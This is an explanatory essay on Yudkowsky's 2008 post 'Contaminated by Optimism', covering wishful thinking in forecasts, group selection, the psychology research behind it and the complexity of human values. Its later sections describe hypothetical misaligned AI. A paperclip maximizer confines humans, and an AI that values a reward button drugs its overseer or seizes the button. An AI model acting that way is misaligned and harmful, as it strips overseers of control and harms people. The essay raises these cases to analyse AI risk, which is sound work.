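# "Contaminated by Optimism": Eliezer Yudkowsky on wishful thinking about AI

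## What does the post argue, and what was it responding to?

"Contaminated by Optimism" is a short essay on wishful thinking in forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 6 August 2008. He argues that a prediction about a non-human process is mostly spoiled from the start if it comes from hope or from a feel for how people behave, because people then look for reasons to believe it. He was thinking mainly of AI, and particularly of the comforting idea that a powerful AI with no interest in human welfare would have its own reasons to treat people well.

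Yudkowsky argues in the post that hope is a bad source of hypotheses and that a good outcome nobody designed is improbable. The first claim is about method and the second is about the world, and a reader could accept either without the other.

### Yudkowsky and the Sequences

In 2008 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern there was what he called Friendly AI, an AI that its builders have deliberately given goals that are good for people. He called an AI without such goals Unfriendly, whether or not it bears anyone ill will. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) had already applied research on human error to how people think about catastrophe.

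Overcoming Bias was a group blog. It launched in November 2006, and its main authors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Yudkowsky wrote eight posts in the eight days up to 6 August. In March 2009 he founded a new community blog, LessWrong, and moved his essays there. He had arranged about half of them into themed series, according to LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, and the essays as a whole became known as the Sequences. An edited selection came out in 2015 as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It contains 333 essays, according to LessWrong's *Rationality*.

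"Contaminated by Optimism" seems to be in none of these collections. It is not in the original sequences, and LessWrong's *All Articles*, an old index of the posts by topic, lists it only under "Group selection". One reader, who thought it among the best things on the site, commented that this was a pity. Its companion piece from two days earlier, "Anthropomorphic Optimism", was not in the original sequences either, but it is essay 151 in the book, in a part called "Fragile Purposes", as the *Rationality Reading Group* notes confirm. People who come across the argument today probably find it there first.

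### The brain as a search process

Yudkowsky (2008) began the companion piece, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, by asking how a number of biologists before 1966, including Wynne-Edwards, came to expect, wrongly, that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They proposed that this would happen through group selection, with groups of restrained foxes outlasting the greedy groups and colonizing the territory left empty. When Michael Wade later bred flour beetles for small populations, the adults began eating the young. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had thought of cannibalism beforehand.

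His answer is a model of how brains come up with ideas. Every agent has a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from most to least wanted. Any real problem allows far too many responses to list and compare, so an efficient brain goes more or less directly to options near the top of its own ranking. A member of a tribe that expects a food shortage may propose that each couple stop at one child. The same person will not even think of proposing that everybody hop on one leg, chew off their toes, or have as many children as possible and then eat the neighbours' daughters.

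A brain that works this way is good for deciding what to do, but it goes wrong when used to predict what something else will do. An option ranks high or low only relative to the process doing the ranking, and natural selection favors different options than people do. Genes that leave more copies of themselves replace genes that leave fewer, and by that measure cannibalism easily beats restraint. So when a biologist wonders what will happen to the foxes, their brain supplies an outcome they would like, and they mistake it for a prediction.

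Anthropomorphism here means predicting a non-human process by asking what a human mind would do in its place. Anthropomorphic optimism is the special case of expecting the process to choose the outcome a human would prefer. Yudkowsky extends this diagnosis to optimism in general. The optimist ranks the possibilities by personal preference and forecasts one near the top, although nothing in the outside world chooses by that ranking. He calls this "optimism in, optimism out" in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*.

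Two readers questioned the model. J Thomas pointed out that humans short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and stopped them from having children, and suggested that Yudkowsky was too optimistic about people. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of something so ugly, only that it would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists. This correction is useful because the relevant ranking is then that of the person forecasting, with the habits of a comfortable modern life, rather than that of humanity at large. The other reader thought that brains do produce bad options but silently drop them. Perhaps they do, but this makes little difference to the forecast, since an option discarded in a moment affects it about as little as one that never came up.

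People rarely state the fallacy openly. A biologist who said "evolution will do it this way because I would" would be easy to correct. But in Yudkowsky's experience, people who hear that evolution (or an AI) does not work as they do seldom withdraw their conclusion and instead find a new reason for it. He thinks the theory of group selection was such a reason, an elaborate argument for a conclusion people had already reached in another way.

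He also suggests that the habit evolved because our ancestors did well by persuading the tribe that what they wanted was good for everyone, and people persuade better when they believe what they say. Michael Vassar, commenting on the post, asked for evidence that sincerity helps, since most people detect lies at about the rate of chance. The evolutionary explanation may well be wrong, but the search model does not depend on it.

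### Why the damage comes so early

"Contaminated by Optimism" followed little more than a day later and takes the search model for granted. Yudkowsky adds that a forecaster with a pleasant idea goes wrong as soon as they start to wonder whether it might be true. Most people would place the error later, when the forecaster accepts the idea without enough evidence.

Yudkowsky begins with the size of the hypothesis space, the set of all possible explanations or predictions for a question. When the space is large, he argues, nearly all the work goes into noticing the right hypothesis, and little is left once it is among a few serious candidates. In a made-up example, about a million explanations start out equally likely, and each piece of evidence eliminates half of those remaining. Eighteen pieces of evidence reduce the list to four, and two more leave only one. Someone who has honestly narrowed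 the list to four has therefore done nine tenths of the work.

If a forecaster adds an explanation to that shortlist out of hope, it sits beside candidates that survived eighteen eliminations, though it has survived none. Even if the forecaster then compares the four fairly, the comparison starts from a false position. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that a person who promotes a hypothesis because of anthropomorphism has already made most of the mistake.

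In principle, a careful reasoner could still recover by remembering that the idea came from nowhere and keeping it at its starting odds of one in a million. Yudkowsky argues from psychology, and partly from his own experience, that people do not do this. He had made such mistakes about AI as a teenager and had watched others repeat them. He cites findings that people look for support more than for contradiction, stop searching once they like the answer, and demand less proof for a welcome idea than for an unwelcome one. He also cites contamination, the effect that gives the essay its title, in which an irrelevant or unsupported idea shifts later judgements, often without the person noticing.

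Together these habits reverse the direction of reasoning. In forward extrapolation, a forecaster starts from how a process works and infers what it will do, without choosing an outcome in advance. In backward rationalization, the forecaster starts from the conclusion they want and looks for reasons it would happen. Yudkowsky thinks this reversal has already happened once someone takes up an idea of this kind and asks, "Could it be true?"

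A forecaster who knows little about the subject will nearly always answer yes to that question. People with strong knowledge can rule things out, as when an engineer rejects plans for a perpetual motion machine before finding the faulty part. Someone with only a vague idea of how a superintelligent AI would make choices has no such grounds for rejecting a pleasant scenario, and with so many scenarios to consider, some will sound convincing. The forecaster then ends up predicting what they hoped for at the start, whatever reasoning came in between.

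### The break with Traditional Rationality

Yudkowsky knew that this conflicted with ordinary good practice. He uses the name Traditional Rationality for the norm that ideas may come from anywhere as long as someone tests them. A traditional rationalist weighs the arguments on both sides, runs an experiment if the question is still open, and accepts the result. That norm doesn't allow anyone to object to an idea merely because of how someone arrived at it. Philosophers call this objection the genetic fallacy.

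He had written about that fallacy less than four weeks before. According to LessWrong's summary of the earlier post, he accepted that there may now be more evidence for a belief than its original justification, but warned that people easily go on believing things from a source they have since rejected. In August he went much further and proposed that people should not take ideas from some sources at all. He argued that people who want to predict something very unlike a human should be afraid of getting ideas from anthropomorphism, and should avoid doing so as far as they can.

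One commenter objected that drawing on past experience to form a hypothesis is fine, and that the mistake is getting too attached to it afterwards. The commenter added that all the human failings on Yudkowsky's list happen afterwards, which is accurate. But Yudkowsky's position depends on the further claim that people favour an idea once they have it even when they feel no attachment to it, so that resolving to stay detached does not help much. The disagreement is about how well people can consider an idea without favouring it, which is a question for experiment.

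The biologists are also a slightly awkward example for Yudkowsky. Scientists did abandon group selection after the data eventually went against it, as the traditional norm requires, so his remaining complaint is about the time and effort lost. That complaint is much more serious when no experiment can be done in time, as with forecasts about the first superintelligent AI, because the decisive test would be to build one.

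Yudkowsky allows an exception when a person already has evidence that something is true and asks how it could be. He considers the question proper and counts this as ordinary Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence. A biologist who had watched foxes limit their litters would have had good reason to ask why they did so. By Yudkowsky's account, the group selectionists had no such observation to start from.

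Yudkowsky recommends forward extrapolation in place of hope. His example is an investor in the subprime crisis who has concluded that an exotic holding (he invents "Danish deuterium derivatives") will keep its value. The investor might have reached this conclusion by following events from one market to the next. Even then, Yudkowsky says, people tend to picture each step going the way they would like. He still thinks this is better than starting from the wish that the holding be safe and making up a story to support it.

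### Paperclips and twenty humans

The AI example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky reports that various people insisted even this AI would keep humans alive. They reasoned that diversity is good for creativity, so humans' different point of view would help the AI get better ideas about paperclips.

Yudkowsky first grants that an AI might want ideas from people, then argues that it would have no evident need to house them in comfort. It could keep each of them in a tiny cell on life support and give them electric shocks on days when they produced too few ideas. It could also copy them onto a small computer and restart them every couple of years. Yudkowsky expects a defender of the hopeful view to answer that happy people are more productive. That may be true, but the defender now relies on a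 second convenient claim to support the first, and both happen to lead to the life the defender already wanted, while the AI has no such wish and isn't looking for a reason to be kind.

Then he attacks the premise. Suppose that human ideas would help a little with paperclips. Someone who wants humanity to survive can stop thinking there, having found a reason for the AI to keep humans, but the AI would go on to compare this use of matter and energy with every other use it could find. Six billion very similar human brains are an inefficient source of variety, and the AI might do better to keep 20 people and randomly disturb the states of their brains. To be kept, humans would have to be the best available use of everything it takes to keep them alive in decent conditions, not merely useful. Yudkowsky thinks this is about as likely as a person picking ants off the pavement and giving them a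 happy colony solely so that they can suggest blog comments.

The point about options that take fewer resources is much the stronger of the two replies. It doesn't depend on psychology, so it would hold just as well if a perfectly neutral forecaster had thought of the diversity argument. It belongs with Yudkowsky's claim that good outcomes are improbable unless someone designs them. He switches between that claim and the one about hope without saying so.

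Readers immediately looked for gaps in the argument. A commenter called steven was not completely sure that a paperclip maximizer would give humans nothing, since it might consider the possibility that it was living in a simulation. He later added that keeping everyone alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. Somebody asked whether steven spent much time making paperclips for the same reason. Another reader objected that an idea with such a tiny prior probability isn't worth thinking about just because we can't be certain it's false. This objection assumes that the probability is tiny, which Yudkowsky supports with a separate argument about how much information it takes to specify a good outcome. Steven's point about resources is harder to dismiss, because the search for options that use fewer resources matters less when keeping everyone alive uses so few.

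Another commenter, Yvain, brought up the free market, where companies that maximize profit under simple laws against force appear to do people a great deal of good without aiming to. This seems similar to a crowd of paperclip maximizers producing a utopia. Yvain suspected that consumer demand brings human wants into the process. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought this had something to do with why markets build air-conditioned houses rather than tiny cells. His pessimism is about processes that human preferences have not shaped.

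### Forecasters and designers

Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to build a Friendly AI, but the essay is for anyone who predicts what an AI will do, including people who will never program one, and he says that many of its conclusions apply to optimism in general. He is sharpest about designers in the comments on the companion piece, where Lara Foster asked how anyone could overcome the problem if every person and every group was tainted. Yudkowsky answered that bridges somehow stay up, and that the way forward was a mathematics of Friendly AI capable of precise predictions. He dismissed vague assurances from "meddling dabblers" about how friendly their own designs would be.

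Yudkowsky wished he could tell hopeful forecasters, "You defeated yourself the moment you knew what you wanted!" A commenter quoted the line back at him, since he knew very well what he wanted from a Friendly AI. In a reply to someone else, Yudkowsky said the rule against deciding what you want applies when you have no control over the outcome. An engineer designing a bridge can start from the wish that it will stand and work back to the girders, but starting from that wish about an existing bridge and working back to reasons for thinking it sound is what the essay warns against. He recognized that people sometimes have partial control, and training an AI without fully understanding the result seems to be one such case.

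## Are the biology and psychology behind it sound?

Yudkowsky supports his advice with one story from biology and several findings from psychology. The biology is less reliable than he makes it look, because the beetle experiment did not turn out quite as he describes and the biologists were relying on more than hope. Most of the psychology has held up better, though it supports a slightly different conclusion from his.

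### The theory of restrained breeding

The best-known version of the idea that restrained groups outlast greedy ones came from the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He thought that animals hold territories, rank one another and gather in displays that let each animal sense how crowded the area is, and that some breed less or not at all when it is too crowded. Much of his evidence came from birds, including Scottish red grouse. Yudkowsky uses foxes as a stand-in, and admits in his 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

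A fox that holds back leaves rabbits for every fox nearby, including the greedy ones and their many cubs, so restraint spreads only if its benefits go mainly to other restrained foxes. In that essay, Yudkowsky also gives the condition mathematically as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the fitness an animal loses by holding back, B is the fitness its neighbors gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbors. If F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.05, B must be more than 20 times C. He also cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones, groups have 25 members, and migrants replace 20% of the dead. Under these conditions, which are favorable to altruism, the two types coexist. Doubling either the group size or the fitness loss lets the selfish type take over.

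So the theory was possible but unlikely, and most biologists dropped it after George Williams attacked it in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). It is less clear that the theory began as a wish. Wynne-Edwards had seen grouse without territories fail to breed, and many animals do have fewer young than they could. A reader of the 2007 essay made the same point about elephants and lions. Yudkowsky answered that individual selection explains such cases, since a bird may leave more surviving young from four large eggs than from eight small ones. He is probably right, but then Wynne-Edwards gave the wrong explanation for something he had observed, and Yudkowsky considers it proper to ask how an observed fact could be so.

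Yudkowsky's account does have some support. Wynne-Edwards explained his idea by comparing it to fishing, where boats ruin a fishery unless their owners agree on limits. That sensible human solution could easily have suggested the biological one. But Yudkowsky infers this from the theory itself, and offers no evidence from the biologists' notes or letters about how they came to it.

### What Wade's beetles did

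For *Group Selections among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade kept red flour beetles in separate populations, 48 per treatment, each started with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and set up the next round. In one treatment he took the new founders from the most crowded populations, and in another from the least crowded. In the control, each population supplied the founders for its own successor. A longer paper, *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977), added a comparison in which he chose the parent populations at random.

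The treatments diverged within three or four rounds. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Competition between individuals had meanwhile shrunk the control populations, which Wade did not select for size, from over 200 adults to about 50.

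In Yudkowsky's summary, the beetles selected for small populations adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Goldsby and colleagues also write that cannibalism was higher in that treatment. But in Wade's own figures, averaged over all the small populations, adults ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control adults did, and about as many as adults in the large populations. The small populations also differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade explained this by saying that a population can be small in many ways. His results don't suggest that the beetles preferred female larvae. If adults in some populations had been eating daughters, the sex ratio should have varied between populations, but Wade recorded it and apparently it did not.

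The populations that laid fewer eggs are awkward for Yudkowsky, who had written in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that, as far as evolution is concerned, restrained breeding for the good of the group is "absolutely ludicrous". The beetles in some of Wade's populations did breed less, though nothing suggests they did it voluntarily.

People prone to wishful thinking could probably have foreseen the cannibalism too. Flinn and Campbell call cannibalism a very important regulator of numbers in this species of flour beetle. Over four days in their experiment, larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females seven and adult males two. Anyone who kept flour beetles could have guessed that selection would act on a habit the beetles already had, though someone who kept foxes would have had less reason to. One commenter on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* suspected Yudkowsky of predicting the theory's downfall after the fact,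 and the suspicion seems fair with regard to the cannibalism.

The experiment also matched the original theory poorly. Wynne-Edwards's groups were supposed to outcompete others by avoiding famine, but Wade selected directly for small populations. His other treatment, in which thriving populations founded new ones, is arguably closer to Wynne-Edwards's idea. In that treatment, group selection kept populations large despite strong individual selection in the opposite direction, and Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism decreased.

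Other experiments have had even more pleasant results. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an essay by an advocate of group selection, describes how the animal breeder William Muir selected hens for egg production. Breeding from the best layer in each cage lowered production, because the best layers were bullies that suppressed the others. Breeding from all the hens in the best cages gave peaceful birds and raised production by 160% in six generations, so someone who predicted that outcome out of wishful thinking would have been right.

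Goldsby and colleagues even produced reproductive restraint in self-replicating computer programs. They divided the programs into 400 groups, rewarded individual programs unequally for five different tasks, and regularly copied the groups that performed the widest range of tasks. Groups under both individual and group selection performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks, compared with fewer than one when only individuals competed. In groups of mixed ancestry, the programs with the most highly rewarded tasks limited their own reproduction, which let the others survive. When 5% of offspring moved to another group, the average fell to three tasks. This is roughly what Yudkowsky's inequality predicts, since migration makes neighbors less related.

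None of this shows that Wynne-Edwards was right. According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, group selection in flour beetles is stronger than the models predict, yet most biologists doubt that it matters much in nature. This leaves the post with a fairly modest point, that selection for a result can produce it in several ways, and a person who already likes one of them may not look for the others. Wade's varied populations illustrate this better than a uniform turn to cannibalism would have. But this is a single example, chosen because the appealing idea failed. Showing that hope is a bad source of hypotheses in general would require knowing how often appealing ideas fail compared with others.

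### Looking for confirmation

Yudkowsky's psychological claims are easier to test. He says that people look for confirmation even of ideas they have no emotional stake in. The standard evidence is an experiment that Peter Wason reported in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they felt sure. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right the first time they announced it. Most had thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two, and tried triples like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule.

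The result is easy to reproduce, but psychologists now interpret it differently. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that trying cases you expect to fit is often a good test. If the real rule is narrower than your guess, some of those cases will fail and show you that you were wrong. This works badly in Wason's task because the real rule is much broader than the guesses. The students were using a sensible habit in a task designed to make it fail, and were not necessarily protecting their ideas.

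Still, this is the closest of the classic studies to Yudkowsky's concern. The students had no reason to want the rule to be "up by two". They got the idea from an unrepresentative example, then collected evidence that agreed with it. A student who tried 1, 2, 3 would have found out at once that the guess was wrong. Working with a second hypothesis also helped a lot. Ryan Tweney and colleagues, in *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task* (1980), asked people to find two complementary rules instead of sorting triples into right and wrong, and most succeeded on their first attempt.

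### Irrelevant numbers and stray ideas

The evidence for contamination is uneven. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

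Anchoring of this kind, where people first consider the number as a possible answer, has replicated very well. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 effects with over 6,000 people in 36 samples. The four anchoring questions produced some of the largest effects, bigger than in the original study. However, the anchors were presented as true facts, for example that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York. It is reasonable to give a true fact some weight, so part of the shift in people's estimates may not have been bias.

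The evidence is weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in *Incidental Environmental Anchors* (2008) that people expected to spend about a third more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. David Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce such effects in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020) and found little sign of them.

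Social priming, the claim that a passing cue changes how people behave, has replicated less well. The two priming effects that failed outright in Klein's project involved glimpses of the American flag and of money. In a famous 1996 experiment, students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it with 120 people and infrared timing in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) and found no effect. In a second experiment, people did slow down, but only when the experimenters had been led to expect it.

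The contamination claim should therefore be limited to ideas that people actually consider, which is also the version Yudkowsky needs for his argument. Research on repetition supports this version too. The philosophical paper *Belief* reviews 45 years of work on the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe claims simply by encountering them repeatedly. The effect extends even to conspiracy theories.

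### Changing one's mind

The claim that people change their minds less often than they expect rests on much less evidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky mention in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that they quietly asked 24 colleagues with two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues gave the job they favored a 66% chance. If those estimates had been accurate, about eight would have taken the other job, but only one did.

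It is a nice result, but it is informal, comes from a small group and concerns choices. A person who leans towards a job may well have good reasons that still hold a month later. That doesn't mean the same person would cling to a mistaken forecast after seeing evidence against it.

Yudkowsky's other point is that people ask whether they may believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. The phrasing comes from Gilovich's book *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991). Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested the idea in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) with a fake medical test. Students put saliva on a strip to find out whether they lacked an enzyme. The strip was ordinary yellow paper and never changed color. Ditto and Lopez told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news waited about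 half a minute longer before accepting that the test was over, and about half of them repeated it, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others.

Later research has found the same pattern many times, especially in politics. Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), and found that liberals and conservatives both rated evidence more favorably when it supported their side. The average correlation was about 0.25. But unwelcome news is often also surprising, and a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to doubt a strip of paper that indicates a disease. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand make this objection to much of the political research in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). People do scrutinize unwelcome evidence more, but it is hard to tell how much of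 this comes from what they want and how much from what they already believed.

### Do people believe what they hope?

Desirability bias, judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, is central to a post about optimism, but it is surprisingly hard to produce in a laboratory. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu showed people grids or jars containing two colors and asked how likely a random draw was to give one of them. People who would win money on that color gave no higher probabilities than people who would lose money on it. Stories about two contestants, one of whom could earn the reader a prize, did not produce a clear effect either.

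Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). They found that desirability had a sizable effect mainly in one old design, in which people guess whether the next card in a deck will be a marked one that wins them money. People do guess the card they want, but they show little bias when asked for a probability instead. When a card could go either way, people lose nothing by guessing the one they would like, so their guesses are weak evidence of what they believe.

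More recent experiments found a clearer effect by using threats. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues briefly showed people striped patterns and asked which way the stripes leaned. In each round, one direction might bring an electric shock. People were worse at recognizing patterns that could lead to a shock, especially when the patterns were hard to make out, and larger payments for accuracy did not significantly help. The effect did not clearly appear when the experiments used gains instead of threats.

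Outside the laboratory, Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor followed American football fans through a season for *Hope over Experience* (2011). The fans were too optimistic about their own teams, and weekly feedback and rewards for accuracy did not eliminate this optimism. But the researchers did not assign the fans to teams, and fans of different teams may have known and read different things about them.

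The bias seems real, but it is weak when people can count the beads and stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and the outcome frightening. Forecasts about powerful AI are ambiguous and, for many people, frightening, so the experiments that failed to find the bias are less reassuring than they might seem. But the people in these studies were a few percentage points off, or somewhat worse at reading a pattern, and none of them treated a one-in-a-million idea as a serious candidate.

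### Does the source do most of the damage?

Yudkowsky has an error of that size in mind. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, he writes that when there are many possible answers, giving one of them attention without evidence is "more than halfway to belief" in it without evidence.

The best support for this comes from *Fault Trees* (1978), in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People with the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". A second group, whose diagram lacked three major branches, should have added the probability of those branches to "all other problems", for a total of about 47%. They gave it only 14% and assigned the rest to the causes still listed, hardly noticing what was missing.

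This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a shortlist very well, but it also shows why it is hard to blame an idea's source for making it seem likely. The experimenters wrote the list, and nobody hoped for a flat battery. In John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people who had to imagine one candidate winning the 1976 presidential election then thought that result more likely. That idea also came from the experiment rather than a wish. If attention alone makes a hypothesis seem more likely, then hope is only one way an idea can get onto the list, and a gloomy or randomly chosen idea should benefit as well.

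The evidence is mixed on whether people can recover once they know the source was bad. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross had people read two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. People went on believing in the connection even after they were told the cases were invented. But *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, combined 32 studies of corrected misinformation and found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average.

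The kind of effort people make to avoid bias matters too. For *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty conflicting studies to read. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. Asking them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. Yudkowsky is therefore right that resolving to stay neutral does little good. His further claim that people should avoid ideas from hope altogether is less convincing, because a specific exercise did help. One commenter on *Contaminated by Optimism* suggested a milder rule, that people who want something to be true should be less impressed by how many supporting arguments they can think of.

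Yudkowsky claims that most of the damage from wishful thinking happens when people think of an idea because they hope it is true. None of the studies here tests this directly, so the claim rests mainly on his own experience. A direct test would have forecasters get the same hypothesis in different ways. Some would arrive at it because they wanted it to be true, some would work it out from a description of the process, and some would get it from a random draw. All of them would then see the same evidence, and the experimenter would compare how far their final probabilities were from the correct one.

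## How improbable is a good outcome that nobody designed?

Yudkowsky's second argument in *Contaminated by Optimism* is that an indifferent process is very unlikely to produce a good outcome, whether or not hope suggested the prediction. He measures this improbability in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so each bit needed to specify a result halves the chance of hitting it blindly. A nice result that takes 10 bits to specify has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming from a process that has nothing to do with niceness.

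A forecaster can use this argument while knowing very little about the process. Someone who doesn't understand a lottery machine can still see that a guessed ticket will probably lose. Yudkowsky offers the calculation to people who know too little to rule out a pleasant scenario directly, and he thinks they are far more likely to fool themselves than the scenario is to be true.

Yudkowsky adds that the probability falls with every further requirement, such as that humans live in good conditions as well as survive. That is right, but the size of the fall depends on how the requirements are connected, so a list of what people want isn't enough to calculate it. If ten requirements are independent and each has an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of improbability. If each is 90% likely to be met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all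 ten is about 35%, or about one and a half bits.

### Where the bits come from

Ten bits is only an example, and Yudkowsky thinks a truly good outcome needs many more. He gives his reasons in an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which describes the Outcome Pump, a device with no mind and no ill will. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user sets a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads.

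The Pump's user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

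A human rescuer would never consider either plan. As Yudkowsky later explained in discussing the biologists and their foxes, people's brains go straight to options they would find acceptable. The wish leaves out everything the user took for granted. The user wants the mother alive, and also unburned, not traumatized and still in touch with her family. They would accept the death of the family dog if it had run for help, but would rather the dog lived. Yudkowsky asks whether they would give up every copy of a Bach fugue to save her. A list of forbidden events that captured all this would have to cover every path the future could take.

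The complexity of value is the claim that what humans want has many parts and no short description captures it. Yudkowsky accepts that the full description is finite, but concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

One reader objected that people come out of burning buildings alive far more often than explosions throw them out. Suppose a rescue has a 1 in 10 chance and an explosion that throws her out has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the user asks only that she be outside within 20 minutes, the Pump lets both outcomes through equally, and a rescue remains 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the settings favor it by more than 10,000 to 1, as they might if they reward distance steeply enough. Other readers answered that the Pump would draw from the possibilities physics allows, and that nobody really knows which of those are most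 likely over a few minutes.

The objection seems right that a complicated wish is fairly safe if the process already tends to grant it and nobody pushes the process very hard. But rescues are common largely because firefighters and neighbors want people to live. A user who relies on the tendency for people to be rescued is relying on existing human values, which an indifferent process would not provide.

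### Understanding values and having them

After language models became good at working out what people mean, some critics read the essay as a failed prediction that AI would never do this. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface rejecting that reading. He pointed out that the example contains no AI, and wrote that it is about the complexity of what people would need to get a superintelligence to want. He had not doubted that a superintelligence could understand or predict human values, which is a separate matter.

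Matthew Barnett, who had criticized the institute's older arguments in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), replied to the preface that he had never accused anyone of making that prediction. He was interested in a function that takes a description of an outcome and reliably returns a number for how good it is, in a form that people can inspect and use. He thought language models had brought such a function much closer. If builders had one, they would only need to get an AI to care about the function's output, which is simple to point to, instead of something as complicated as human morality.

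Yudkowsky answered that nobody can just plug a function into an AI, because the function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that cares about the button may drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that human supervisors could stay in control, partly because judging work tends to be easier than producing it.

Yudkowsky is right about what the essay says, and Barnett agreed that the parable was not wrong. But Barnett's function affects the number of bits needed, because the length of a description depends on what the listener already has. Dictating a novel to someone takes days, but if they are in a library that has the book, they need only the title. Similarly, if a trained model already contains a usable picture of human values, it may take little extra information to pick that picture out. Somebody still has to do so,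 however, and the model also contains many other things that could be picked out with little information.

Another participant in the thread noticed that the argument depends less on complexity than it seems to. A process that picks an AI's goal blindly is very unlikely to pick the one people chose beforehand, even if that goal is fairly simple. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from assuming that the process is blind.

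### How much can a clever argument add?

Yudkowsky finds it extremely suspicious when someone starts with a nice result in mind, searches for a reason to expect it, and finds a brilliant one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a search for a convincing argument always succeeds if the conclusion is true and succeeds 5% of the time if it is false. Success on the first search is then 20 times as likely if the conclusion is true, which raises the conclusion's probability from 1 in 1,024 to about 1.9%.

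Now suppose the forecaster was willing to make ten attempts and mentions only the one that worked. Ten attempts will produce at least one convincing argument for a false conclusion about 40% of the time. Such an argument is then only about two and a half times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, so the conclusion's probability rises to just 0.24%.

| Probability before the argument | After one convincing argument from one attempt | After one convincing argument from up to ten attempts |
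|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | about 1.9% | about 0.24% |
| 1 in 4 | about 87% | about 45% |

The right-hand column shows the harm from hope, since people who want a conclusion search longer for arguments to support it. But the starting probability matters more. If it is 1 in 4, the conclusion still has a 45% chance of being true after a hopeful searcher finds a convincing argument. If it is 1 in 1,024, even a neutral forecaster who finds a convincing argument at the first attempt should give the conclusion less than a 2% chance.

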